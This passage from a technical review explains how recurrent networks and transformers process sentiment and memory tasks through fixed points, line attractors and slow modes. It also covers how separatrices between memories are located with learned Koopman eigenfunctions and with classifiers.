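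The eigenvalue of this mode is close to 1, so λᵏ hardly depends on k, and a word counts about the same wherever it appears. In this approximation, the network gives each word a score and adds up the scores, just as a bag-of-words classifier does. Such a classifier is a much simpler model that ignores word order.

### How long the memory lasts

To turn an eigenvalue into a memory span, Maheswaranathan and colleagues set λᵗ equal to e^(−t/τ) and solved for τ:

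τ = |1/ln|λ||.

For a decaying mode, τ is the number of words after which about 37% of a contribution remains. Reviews in the Yelp data average about 175 words.

| Eigenvalue | τ in words | Share left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | less than a millionth |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 84% |

The slowest mode in the LSTM had a τ of roughly 1,000 words, the next two had a τ of about 100, and the rest decayed faster. Only the slowest mode could therefore preserve most of the first word's contribution until the end of an average review, while the next two would keep about a sixth of it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues studied only the slowest mode, but they acknowledge that several modes probably contribute to the network's performance.

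### How well the linear description fits

Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed each next state twice, once with the full LSTM and once with its linearisation at the nearest fixed point. The two differed by around 10% of the length of the full LSTM's state. But most words barely move the state, so predicting no movement might also give a fairly small error.

Both calculations also started from the LSTM's true state at every word, which kept errors from building up. When the linear system derived from the LSTM's Jacobians ran on its own, small errors accumulated and its trajectory diverged from the true one. It was also much worse than the LSTM at classifying reviews, so it can't replace the LSTM. However, a linear model trained directly on the task was only around 3% worse than the LSTM.

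Smith and colleagues later tried to solve this problem by training a recurrent network together with a system that switches between its linearisations. A small second network chooses the point to linearise around at each step. The switching system followed whole trajectories with little error on a three-bit memory task and on a task that required adding up one of two noisy signals, but they didn't test it on sentiment. The joint training also changed the fixed points that the network learned on the memory task. The method may therefore produce a network that is easier to explain, but it doesn't explain a network already trained without it.

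Accuracy on the test reviews gives another way to judge the word-counting account:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37% | 88.53% | 79.74% |
| Vanilla | 92.96% | 87.08% | 78.09% |
| Update gate | 95.67% | 87.96% | 77.74% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 86.86% | 80.25% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 86.93% | 80.09% |

On IMDB, the bag-of-words model beat all four recurrent networks, so there was no extra accuracy to explain. On Yelp, the three gated networks beat it by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues acknowledged that counting positive and negative words can't explain how a network handles "not bad", and they suspected that the gated networks had some further mechanism for negation.

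### How the networks handle "not" and "extremely"

A year later, two of the same researchers looked for that mechanism. In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) first shuffled the words of the Yelp test reviews. The GRU's accuracy fell by about 4%, close to that of a bag-of-words model, so its advantage over that model depended on word order.

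They then invented a toy language in which each ordinary word had a value from −2 to 2. The language also had two modifiers. One, like "extremely", doubled the value of the next word, and the other, like "not", reversed the sign of the next four. They trained a GRU to report the running total. It developed a line attractor, and ordinary words moved the state along it. The modifiers pushed the state off the line, for one step after "extremely" and four after "not".

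Because the input Jacobian B depends on the state, the word "bad" can have one effect when the state is on the line and the opposite effect after "not" has moved the state off it. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the single mode most involved in "extremely", the word lost its effect. Removing a pair of modes eliminated the effect of "not".

They didn't know which words in real reviews were modifiers, so they measured how much B changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. Most words changed it very little. Those that changed it a lot included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also less obvious ones such as "worst" and "zero", which changes the meaning of "stars" in a review.

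These modifiers pushed the GRU's state into an almost flat region, where two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation. Intensifiers and negators lay on opposite sides. The average time constants along the two directions were 2.6 and 4.3 words. At the slower rate, 31% of a modifier's displacement remains after five words and about 10% after ten. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo write that the effects last for tens of words, which seems long given these averages, though the effects of some modifiers decayed more slowly.

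They also tested whether the network needs this region by removing, after every word, the part of the state that lay in a three-dimensional version of it. Accuracy fell by as much as it did when they shuffled the words, while removing three random directions made almost no difference. In their example sentences, "not" and "extremely" lost their effect, but the network still added up the ordinary words. This is better evidence than the 2019 paper offered for the line attractor, because a specific intervention disabled one ability and left another intact.

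The GRU also gave extra weight to the beginning and end of a review. Its learned starting state lay off the line, in a position that acted like an intensifier. A word's effect on the readout was initially large and took about 50 words to settle, so the last words counted for more. Removing the first effect lowered test accuracy by only 0.17% (68 reviews), and removing the second lowered it by 0.05% (20 reviews).

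Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used their findings to improve the bag-of-words model. They added 400 modifiers, each switching on additional word weights that faded exponentially over the following words, and similar effects for the beginning and end of a review. These additions raised its accuracy on Yelp from 93.57% to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU's 95.84%. On IMDB, the improved model reached 90.75%, better than the GRU's 89.63% but below the LSTM's 91.59%.

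This is an impressive result for a model whose parts people can read, but it is a limited test of the explanation. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained the improved model on the reviews instead of copying its weights from the GRU, and two models with similar accuracy may still make different mistakes. The vanilla network had no clear modifier region and barely distinguished "awesome" from "not awesome". They attribute this to the difficulty of training such networks, since a vanilla network could in principle use the same mechanism.

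### From two classes to several

A line of slow points is enough to compare positive with negative evidence. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) trained networks to sort news articles into three topics and found that the slow points formed a rough triangle, with one corner for each topic. A word like "football" moved the state toward the sports corner. With four topics, a GRU's slow points formed a tetrahedron.

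Three topics need only two dimensions because the answer depends on the differences between the three scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the answer unchanged, so the network doesn't need a dimension for that change. In general, N separate classes require N − 1 dimensions, and Aitken and colleagues confirmed this for up to ten classes in an artificial language.

Networks trained on star ratings did not follow this pattern. Five unrelated classes would need four dimensions, but these networks used mainly two. One roughly tracked how positive the review was and the other how intense it was, so "okay" counted as evidence for three stars. When a text could have several labels at once, each label needed its own dimension, so two labels gave a square. Aitken and colleagues could predict these shapes from the training data alone by counting how often each word appeared in each class.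 Because these counts don't depend on the network, this goes further than describing a network after the fact.

The shape also depended on how strongly training penalised large weights. Under a stronger penalty, the four-topic tetrahedron collapsed into a square. In 26 of 30 networks, sports sat opposite business, and words that counted for one of these topics tended to count against the other. In the star-rating networks, raising the penalty first removed their ability to use word order, then reduced the plane to a line, and finally to a point. At that stage no mode lasted as long as an average review, yet the networks still did better than chance, and Aitken and colleagues couldn't explain how.

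Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026), in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, studied networks that sort short requests, such as asking for music or a weather forecast, into seven classes. They found three to five separate stable points, along with saddles, rather than the continuous six-dimensional region that the earlier work would suggest. The numbers varied with the architecture and size of the network, so the type of task isn't enough to predict a network's fixed points. The final states still formed seven clear clusters, so a class can have its own region without having its own attractor. The networks in this comparison had only 10 or 16 units, while Aitken and colleagues' GRUs had 256 for natural text, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier work.

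### Sentiment in transformers

A transformer keeps separate activations for every word and can look back at earlier ones directly, so it doesn't need a slow mode to carry sentiment to the end of a review. It may still represent sentiment along a line, with positive at one end and negative at the other. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found a single direction of this kind in GPT-2 and Pythia models. When they removed it, classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank lost 76% of its accuracy above chance. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction at commas, where the model had collected the sentiment of the preceding words.

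In a small GPT-2 model, a word such as "doubt" in "don't doubt it" began on the negative side in the early layers and moved to the positive side in later ones. Tigges and colleagues found this reversal in 78% to 100% of their 27 examples, depending on how they estimated the sentiment direction. The model corrected for negation as it processed the word through successive layers, whereas the GRU's brief excursion off the line prepared for the correction before the word arrived.

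A single direction also misses much of the difference between positive and negative text. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, compared how Llama, Mistral and Gemma models represent positive and negative descriptions of the same events. The average difference between the two representations pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience. But for an individual pair, this direction typically accounted for only 17% to 30% of the squared length of the difference. Part of the rest reflected whether the text was formal or casual, or written for specialists or children.

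## Many networks trained on the same task

Sussillo and Barak mapped the three-bit memory using a single trained network. Training from another random starting point might have led to different fixed points, in which case the map would describe only that network rather than the task. To test this, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained thousands of networks and compared their fixed points (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019).

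They used the same four architectures as in their work on sentiment: vanilla, update gate, GRU and LSTM. Each came in three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units), with four strengths of penalty on large weights and two nonlinear functions. The functions were tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, and ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and rises in a straight line for positive ones. They trained each of the 96 combinations from 30 random starts, which gave 2,880 networks per task. The three tasks were the three-bit memory, the sine generator and context-dependent integration.

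### Context-dependent integration

In this task, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and has to report the running total of the cued signal while ignoring the other. The task comes from *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex* (2013), in which Mante, Sussillo and colleagues trained two monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and judge either their direction of motion or their colour, depending on a cue. The monkeys answered with an eye movement.

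Mante and colleagues found that the irrelevant signal reached the prefrontal cortex rather than being filtered out early on. They trained a recurrent network on the same problem to see how the cortex could then ignore the signal. The network had an approximate line attractor in each context, and the state's position along it recorded the evidence for one choice over the other. The left eigenvector of the slow mode, which they called the selection vector, changed with the context.

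A system with three coordinates, c for the choice, m for motion and k for colour, is enough to show the idea:

dc/dt = αm + βk, dm/dt = −m, dk/dt = −k.

Every state with m = k = 0 is a fixed point, so the c axis is a line attractor. A motion pulse that raises m by 0.1 fades quickly, but adds 0.1α to c as it does. This permanently raises c by 0.1 in the motion context, where α = 1 and β = 0, but leaves c unchanged in the colour context, where α = 0 and β = 1. The selection vector is (1, α, β). The pulse is equally visible in m in both contexts, so an irrelevant signal can show up in recordings without affecting the choice.

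### Shared fixed points, different geometry

Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared their networks in two ways. The first, SVCCA, compares the geometry of the networks' activity. It keeps the main directions of variation in each network's activity, then finds the linear transformations that make the two networks correlate as strongly as possible. The distance between the networks is one minus the average correlation.

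The second comparison ignores geometry and uses only which fixed points lead to which. For the three-bit memory, they started each network 100 times a small distance from every fixed point and recorded where the state ended up. This gives a graph whose nodes are fixed points and whose edges carry the probability of moving from one to another. For dx/dt = x − x³, with the fixed points in the order −1, 0, 1, the probabilities form a matrix with rows (1, 0, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, 0, 1). Bending the state space would move the fixed points but leave this matrix unchanged. They matched fixed points across networks by sorting them by the output each one produces, then measured the distance between the networks' matrices.

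The geometry differed systematically with the architecture and the nonlinear function on all three tasks. On context-dependent integration, trained ReLU networks were closer, on average, to untrained ReLU networks than to trained tanh networks. A high SVCCA score between a network and a brain recording may therefore depend little on what the network has learned.

The fixed points varied much less. For both the three-bit memory networks and the sine generators, they were very similar across architectures, with broadly the same layouts that Sussillo and Barak had found. On the integration task, all the architectures had approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of points along them depended on the nonlinear function. The vanilla networks integrated with a single mode of eigenvalue 1, while the gated ones used many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

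A weakness of comparing graphs is that it works only for networks with the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded networks with an unusual number, less than 10% of the total, and these are the most likely to differ from the rest. The shared layout is typical of the task, but an individual network may differ from it, as Sussillo and Barak's did in having redundant saddles.

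### Tasks with several solutions

Other tasks give a less tidy picture. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, began with a network of two units and four weights:

dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x).

Each network's state starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) after 10 units of time. Training 10,000 of these networks from random weights produced several kinds of solution. Some networks have a stable fixed point near the target, some have a cycle that passes near it, and in others the state passes through the target and then decays to zero. All of them give the correct state at time 10, and the task doesn't specify what should happen afterwards.

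They also trained 400 larger networks, with 20 to 50 units, on each of three tasks and found the same variety. The networks' settings were identical apart from size. In one task, a network had to compare the heights of two pulses separated by a delay. Some networks stored the first pulse using approximate fixed points, and others used cycles. Both kinds did well within the training range, but with larger pulses and longer delays, the outputs of networks with cycles began to oscillate.

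Another task required a network to measure the interval between two pulses, then wait for the same interval before responding. Turner and colleagues simplified each network into a graph of its possible histories, and four types of graph covered 93% of the 400 networks. In one type, the first pulse starts a countdown from the longest interval, and the second pulse sets the state back to an earlier point on the same path. If the second pulse comes too late, the network responds before that pulse arrives. The mix of types depended on the architecture, and the most common type among GRUs never appeared among the vanilla networks.

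Turner and colleagues conjecture that the 2019 tasks constrain a network more because they require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own tasks require one only at the end. This fits their results on context-dependent integration, where the networks differed only in degree.

Yet even on that task, the agreement between trained networks may come from the training method. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, started from the fact that a pulse i moves the state along the line attractor by s·i, where s is the selection vector. To solve the task, a network needs s·i to be larger when the pulse is relevant (R) than when it is irrelevant (I). The difference can be split exactly:

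s_R·i_R − s_I·i_I = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī.

Bars denote averages over the two contexts, and Δ denotes the value when the input is relevant minus the value when it is irrelevant. The first term captures how context changes the way the input enters the network, and the second captures how it changes the recurrent dynamics, as in the example with α and β. Pagan and colleagues split the first term by whether the change in input lies along the line attractor or at right angles to it. A change along the line affects the choice immediately, while a change at right angles to it or in the recurrent dynamics takes time to have an effect.

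Most of 1,000 trained networks relied mainly on changing the selection vector, as Mante and colleagues had reported. But networks could also be constructed with any mixture of the three mechanisms, and these performed the task and produced average activity much like the prefrontal recordings. Seven rats trained on a version of the task with sounds differed widely in how quickly context affected their neural responses. This speed was correlated with how much weight each rat gave to early and late sounds (a correlation of −0.73), so the differences were unlikely to be just noise.

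Finding a line attractor therefore doesn't establish how a network selects its input. The choice of variables also matters, because the linearisation that Mante and colleagues used could not have detected changes in the input in their type of network. The monkey data don't establish how the input is selected either. In *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024) fitted those data with two models, one with recurrent dynamics that depend on context and one with slightly different inputs in each context, and the two performed equally well.

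Networks can solve some of these standard tasks without fixed-point attractors, although ordinary training tends to find them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that resembles a linear function of its predecessors' activity. The later networks keep information in patterns of activity that continue to change, and they sometimes do better than ordinary networks under unfamiliar conditions.

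### What controls the spread

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks to find out what makes solutions more or less alike. The tasks were remembering several bits, generating sine waves, comparing two pulses, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They compared the networks' dynamics by fitting a linear rule to each network's activity and comparing the rules. They compared the weight matrices after matching up the units as well as possible. To compare behaviour, they measured how much the networks' errors varied on trials or delays twice as long as in training.

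| Change | Differences in dynamics | Differences in weights | Differences in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | smaller | larger | smaller |
| Stronger feature learning | smaller | larger | larger |
| Larger network | smaller | smaller | smaller |
| Penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights | smaller | smaller | smaller |

Feature learning is the extent to which training changes a network's internal activity instead of relying on its initial random features. Huang and colleagues held it constant when they varied network size, because widening a network without this control tends to weaken feature learning and can make the dynamics more varied.

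Fewer kinds of dynamics can solve a more demanding task, even though the weights that produce them become more diverse. This is encouraging for fixed-point analysis. When Huang and colleagues required networks to report the size of the difference between two pulses as well as its sign, the networks developed extra line attractors and their dynamics became more alike. However, the study's measure of dynamics doesn't locate fixed points, so it provides only indirect evidence about them. Stronger feature learning also made dynamics more similar but behaviour on longer trials more varied, so networks with similar dynamics on familiar inputs may still fail differently on others.

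*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* reports different internal structures in networks trained on the same task with the same objective, and recommends training several networks when analysing one. The partial independence of the units behind one slow rhythm largely persisted across training runs, which makes it a better candidate for a general mechanism than a feature seen only once.

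### One network, many tasks

A single network can also use the same fixed points for different tasks. Driscoll and colleagues, who trained the direction-memory network described earlier, also trained networks on 15 related tasks at once, with an extra input that specified the current task. They found that tasks with a common component shared a "dynamical motif", their term for a set of fixed points and surrounding motion that together do a particular job. Tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring attractor, and two tasks that required remembering only a category used the same pair of stable points.

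They tested for sharing by again blending the inputs for two tasks in small steps and following the fixed points. For the two category tasks, the relevant unstable point moved smoothly from one task to the other. For a pair of tasks with little in common, the relevant point jumped partway through and its stability changed. As with the ring, such a jump doesn't rule out sharing.

Driscoll and colleagues then silenced groups of units that were active in particular parts of the tasks. Silencing one group stopped the ring attractor from rotating to the position where it drives the output. This impaired performance on tasks with a delayed response and left the other tasks largely intact. The fixed points for the earlier part of the impaired tasks hardly moved, so the damage was specific to one motif.

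They also tested whether a network could reuse its motifs for a new task: remembering a direction and then responding in the opposite one. They froze all the existing weights and trained only the new task's input weights, one per unit. A network trained on just two tasks, one with opposite responses and one with memory, learned the new task about as well as a network trained on all 14 others. Networks without earlier training on opposite responses learned much more slowly and less reliably.

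Driscoll and colleagues found shared motifs in much larger networks without noise as well as in small ones, so the need to save units may not explain the sharing. They suspect that it reflects overlap between the tasks. None of their tasks required cycles, and they caution that fixed points may not be a good way to describe tasks whose inputs change continuously.

### Training a readable approximation alongside the network

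All these analyses begin after training is over. Smith and colleagues instead train their switching system, the Jacobian switching linear dynamical system, alongside the network. It has its own state a(t), which it updates by

a(t) = e(t) + J(a(t−1) − e(t)) + Bw(t),

where w(t) is the input measured from a reference value, and J and B are the recurrent network's own Jacobians at the point e(t). A small second network picks e(t) from the previous state a(t−1).

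The formula is a good approximation only if e(t) is close to a fixed point, because it leaves out any movement at e(t) itself. Training therefore minimises a weighted sum of four terms: the recurrent network's error on the task, the linear system's error on the task, the squared movement of the recurrent network at each e(t), and the squared distance between the two systems' states. In the three-bit memory experiment the weights were 3, 1, 100 and 10, in that order, with the largest on movement at e(t).

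Smith and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts for each method, on three-bit memory and context-dependent integration. On new trials, the switching system's average error when running on its own for all 25 steps was much smaller than the standard method's when predicting only one step ahead. However, 25 steps is short compared with the reviews in the sentiment experiments.

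The drawback is that joint training changes the fixed points on the three-bit memory. The jointly trained GRU had eight points that were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, in place of the usual stable points, and further marginal points in place of the saddles. At each memory, the leading left eigenvectors selected only the pulses that would flip a bit. Joint training produced this new layout even when Smith and colleagues started from the weights of an ordinary GRU.

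On context-dependent integration, joint training made little difference to the fixed points. The network still had a line attractor in each context, a single mode with eigenvalue 1, and a selection vector nearly at right angles to the irrelevant input. The explanation is therefore more likely to carry over to ordinary networks on this task than on the three-bit memory. Smith and colleagues add that a poor fit after joint training would suggest that linear pieces around fixed points are the wrong description of that network.

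## Finding the boundary between two memories in a recurrent network

A large disturbance, such as a distracting input, will replace one memory in a recurrent network with another if it leaves the state on the other side of the separatrix, the boundary between the two memories' basins of attraction. The fixed points and their eigenvalues don't determine where this boundary lies, and two networks with the same fixed points can have different separatrices.

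The earlier example dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = −y has the vertical line x = 0 as its separatrix. The following system has a curved one:

dx/dt = (x − y²) − (x − y²)³ − 2y²

dy/dt = −y

Both systems have fixed points at (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), with the same Jacobian at each, so fixed-point analysis can't distinguish them. But in the second system, the quantity s = x − y² follows ds/dt = s − s³, so the separatrix is the parabola x = y². If a disturbance moves the state from the memory at (1, 0) to (1, 1.2), the first system returns to (1, 0). In the second, s is now −0.44, so the state ends at the other memory, (−1, 0).

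### A function that is zero on the separatrix

Sussillo and Barak's function q is zero at fixed points. Dabholkar and Barak wanted a similar function, ψ, that is zero on the separatrix. They started from the inverse of the time a state takes to reach an attractor, which falls to zero at the separatrix. A function that grows exponentially along every trajectory behaves in the same way:

ψ(x(t)) = ψ(x(0))e^(λt), with λ positive.

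Differentiating with respect to time gives the condition

∇ψ · F = λψ.

Here ∇ψ lists the slope of ψ along each coordinate, and ∇ψ · F is the rate at which ψ changes as the state moves. Mathematicians call a function that meets this condition a Koopman eigenfunction with eigenvalue λ.

If ψ is continuous, it must be zero along any trajectory that follows the separatrix into a saddle. A nonzero ψ would grow without limit along the way, but continuity requires it to approach its finite value at the saddle. Inside a basin, ψ can be nonzero, and it then becomes infinite at the attractor.

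For dx/dt = x − x³, the function is ψ = x/√|1 − x²|. Between −1 and 1, its slope is 1/(1 − x²)^(3/2). Multiplying the slope by the velocity, x(1 − x²), gives x/√(1 − x²), which equals ψ, so the condition holds with λ = 1. It also holds beyond −1 and 1. ψ is zero only at x = 0, the separatrix. The function also gives the travel times from the first section. ψ is 0.1005 at x = 0.1 and 0.577 at x = 0.5, a ratio of 5.74, and the travel time between these points is the natural logarithm of that ratio, 1.75. For the system with the curved separatrix, replacing x with x − y² gives a ψ that is zero on the parabola.

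Koopman eigenfunctions were used to describe stability boundaries before they were applied to trained networks. *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator* (2014) identifies the stable manifold of a saddle as the set where all eigenfunctions with unstable eigenvalues are zero. Umathe and Vaidya (2023), in *Spectral Koopman Method for Identifying Stability Boundary*, build a basin's whole boundary from such sets. Their theorem requires every trajectory on the boundary to end at a fixed point, which they say an analyst has to verify for each system, and their algorithm starts from a saddle that the analyst has already found. Dabholkar and Barak instead train a neural network to compute ψ, which they can do without first finding the saddle.

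### Training a second network to compute ψ

The second network takes a state of the recurrent network and returns a single number, ψ. In most experiments it had 20 layers of 400 units. At each training step, Dabholkar and Barak draw 1,000 random states, compute ∇ψ · F and λψ at each one, and adjust the second network's weights to bring these two values closer together. Training requires only the velocity F at the sampled states, so it doesn't involve simulating trajectories.

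If the loss were just the squared difference between the two sides, the network could reduce it to zero by returning ψ = 0 everywhere. Dabholkar and Barak therefore minimise a ratio:

mean of [∇ψ(x) · F(x) − λψ(x)]² / mean of [∇ψ(x) · F(x) − λψ(x′)]²,

where x′ is a different state, picked at random from the same batch. Making ψ ten times smaller makes both means a hundred times smaller and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the network gains nothing by shrinking ψ. A ratio near one means that the two sides match no better at the same state than at two unrelated states.

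The choice of λ doesn't affect where the boundary is, because raising ψ to a power α multiplies the eigenvalue by α without moving its zeros. It does affect how well training converges. Dabholkar and Barak used λ = 1 for the simplest systems and 0.1 for a 64-unit network.

### Solutions that miss the separatrix

A function can satisfy ∇ψ · F = λψ and still fail to show the separatrix. One reason is that the product of two eigenfunctions is also an eigenfunction, whose eigenvalue is the sum of theirs. Monfared, Malhotra and colleagues (2026) use this property in *On the algebra of Koopman eigenfunctions and on some of their infinities* to generate many eigenfunctions from a few, but here it also allows unwanted solutions. A function that equals 1 in one basin and 0 in the other is constant along each trajectory, so it is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue zero. Multiplying the correct ψ by this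 function gives another solution with the same λ that is zero throughout one basin.

To discourage such solutions, Dabholkar and Barak add a balance term to the loss, equal to the squared mean of ψ divided by its variance. This term is small when ψ is positive in one basin and negative in the other.

The other problem arises when there are several boundaries. In the earlier system dx/dt = x − x³, dy/dt = y − y³, the lines x = 0 and y = 0 separate the four attractors. If A(x) and B(y) are the eigenfunctions of the two separate equations, A^μ B^(1−μ) satisfies the condition for any μ. With μ = 1 the function depends only on x, so its zeros give the boundary x = 0 but not the boundary y = 0.

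The remedy is to train several functions on different samples and combine them by taking their geometric mean, which is zero wherever any one of them is. To choose the samples, Dabholkar and Barak draw a straight line between two attractors and simulate the network from the line's midpoint to find which basin it is in. They keep the half of the line whose ends lie in different basins and repeat until the midpoint is very close to the separatrix. They then sample training states at several distances around this point, so that ψ learns both the separatrix's fine detail nearby and its overall shape.

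These problems occurred when several networks were trained without the remedies on a two-unit memory of two bits. Some of the resulting functions were zero across whole basins, and others captured only one of the two boundaries. The remedies also depend on knowing the attractors. If the search for fixed points has missed one, nobody will sample the boundary around it, and the loss can be low even though that boundary is missing.

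### Tests on networks and other systems

Dabholkar and Barak trained a three-unit GRU to remember two bits, which gave it four stable fixed points. Two learned functions each captured the separatrix along one direction, and together they divided the state space into the basins of attraction of the four memories.

They then studied an 11-variable model of gut bacteria that other researchers had fitted to data from mice with *Clostridioides difficile* infections after antibiotic treatment. The model has five stable states, and they looked for the boundary between a healthy one and a diseased one. They trained ψ in all 11 dimensions and compared its zeros with a boundary found by simulating a grid of starting states on a flat slice through both stable states. The two boundaries matched well on the slice, but this comparison doesn't check the rest of the 11-dimensional boundary.

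Another test used a system with no fixed points. The state circles at constant speed while its radius r follows dr/dt = (r − 2) − (r − 2)³, which gives stable cycles at r = 1 and r = 3 and an unstable one at r = 2. The learned ψ was correctly zero at r = 2. Umathe and Vaidya's theorem doesn't cover this case, since no trajectory on the boundary ends at a fixed point. However, Dabholkar and Barak switched to a different kind of network for ψ here and turned off the balance term, so an analyst can't yet apply the method without adjusting it.

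The largest network in the article had 64 units and stored one bit. (The main text calls it a vanilla network and an appendix calls it a GRU.) Its 63-dimensional separatrix can't be plotted, so Dabholkar and Barak drew random smooth curves from one attractor to the other, each of which has to cross the separatrix. They simulated the network from 100 points along each curve to find the crossing, then compared it with the point where ψ changed sign. The two points agreed closely across the curves, though Dabholkar and Barak show this in a plot and give no error figure. All the curves start and end at the attractors and bend only moderately, so the agreement is little evidence about more remote parts of the state space.

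In the first method, ψ is infinite at the attractors, which makes it hard for a network to learn. Their follow-up article, *Separatrix Locator* (UniReps), replaces the condition with ∇ψ · F = λ(ψ − ψ³), so that ψ is −1 at one attractor, 0 on the separatrix and 1 at the other attractor. In effect, this maps every state of a large network to a position on the line in the x − x³ example. They tested this version on a published 668-unit network fitted to recordings from the motor cortex of mice, and again found close agreement along random curves.

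### The smallest push that changes a memory

Once ψ is known, an analyst can search for the smallest disturbance that changes the final state. Dabholkar and Barak minimise |ψ(x)| plus a penalty on the squared distance between x and the starting state, which leads to a nearby point on the separatrix. Pushing the state slightly past that point should switch the network to the other memory.

The smallest push that moves a network from one memory to another can point well away from the second memory, as it does in the system with the parabolic separatrix. The straight path from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) crosses the separatrix at the origin, a distance of 1. The nearest points on the parabola are (0.5, 0.71) and (0.5, −0.71), at a distance of 0.87. The smallest push therefore points about 55 degrees away from the direction of (−1, 0), and once the state has crossed the separatrix, the network's dynamics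 carry it to that memory.

The trained networks behaved the same way. In the three-unit GRU, a push guided by ψ switched the memory, while a push of equal size aimed directly at the target memory failed. In the 64-unit and 668-unit networks, the push found with ψ was shorter than both the distance to the separatrix along the direct line and the distance to the crossings on the random curves. These are good tests of the explanation because it predicts both the direction and the size of an intervention. The search could have settled on a local minimum, so the true smallest push may be shorter.

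Researchers in other fields have studied the same quantity. *Stability threshold approach for complex dynamical systems* (2015) defines a stability threshold as the shortest distance from an attractor to the edge of its basin. A smaller push cannot move the system out of the basin, and a larger one can do so only in certain directions. In fluid mechanics, *An optimisation approach for analysing nonlinear stability with transition to turbulence* (2014) calls the smallest disturbance that causes an escape the minimal seed, and stresses that it is unrelated to the disturbance a linear analysis would identify.

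Which push is smallest depends on how one measures size. *Computing Resilience Measures in Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses straight-line distance but warns that it may not suit every system. Anyone who uses it for a network fitted to a brain is assuming that an experimenter can push every neuron equally easily. An experimenter who can stimulate only a few neurons would need to restrict the search to those.

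The distance to the boundary also affects how well a network does its task. *Global continuation as a complement to traditional continuation and bifurcation analysis* (2026) examines echo state networks, whose recurrent weights stay random while training adjusts the output, on a two-bit memory task. Errors were lowest when the network had exactly one stable point per class, the basins were of similar size, and the input needed to switch between them was neither too small nor too large. Small disturbances can erase a memory if switching is too easy, and the network can miss an input meant to switch it if switching is too hard.

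### Reading the boundary from a classifier

Crabtree, Georgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Learning of Separatrices*, propose a more direct way to find the boundary between basins. They simulate a system from many starting states, label each state with its basin, and train a classifier to predict the label. They then run the classifier repeatedly, switching off random units each time. If its predictions for a state vary between runs, that state probably lies near a boundary. They keep the most uncertain 10% of states and train a generative model on them to produce more like them.

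The classifier needs only starting states and their outcomes, not equations, so it would suit recordings from a brain or an ecosystem. Dabholkar and Barak's method requires the velocity at any state they choose to sample, which can be computed for a trained network because its update rule is available. The classifier learns from labels for every basin in its training data, so it is less likely than their method to leave out a known basin.

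The labels require simulations, which take longest near the separatrix. Dabholkar and Barak argue that solving for ψ avoids these long simulations. Training took five minutes for the 64-unit network and up to 20 minutes for the gut model, but they give no timings for labelling by simulation.

So far, the classifier has been tested only on systems with two or three variables, none of them a recurrent network. In the two-variable tests, Crabtree and colleagues measured how closely the generated points matched the classifier's own uncertain points, which doesn't show whether either set lay on the true boundary. For the Lorenz system, at settings where it has two stable points, they compared the generated points with a reference boundary. The generated points lay near 99% of that boundary, up from 96.7% with the classifier alone, and the average distance between the two sets fell from 3.05 to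 1.58. But the largest error was 20.58, slightly more than the distance of about 20.1 between the two attractors, so part of the boundary was badly wrong despite the improved average.

Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier is also uncertain where it has seen few examples, so it can predict boundaries that don't exist. If most of the examples come from one basin, the predicted boundary tends to shift into the other. Simulating from both sides of a false boundary easily exposes it, and this check works equally well for ψ.

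### How much a learned boundary explains

The network that computes ψ for the 64-unit memory has about three million weights, while the memory network has 4,096 recurrent weights, or three times as many if it is a GRU. Both networks are opaque, but ψ helps by reducing the state's 64 numbers to one, whose sign gives the memory that the state will reach. This doesn't explain how the weights determine where the boundary lies. For networks made of linear pieces, *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (2025) computes the boundary from the network's own equations instead.

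Dabholkar and Barak also do not prove that a small training loss guarantees a small error in the boundary's position. Near the separatrix, an error e in the value of ψ moves its zero by roughly e divided by the slope of ψ, so a tiny error can put the boundary far from its true position where ψ is nearly flat. For now, the only way to check the position is to simulate more states, and no practical number of simulations can cover a 63-dimensional surface.

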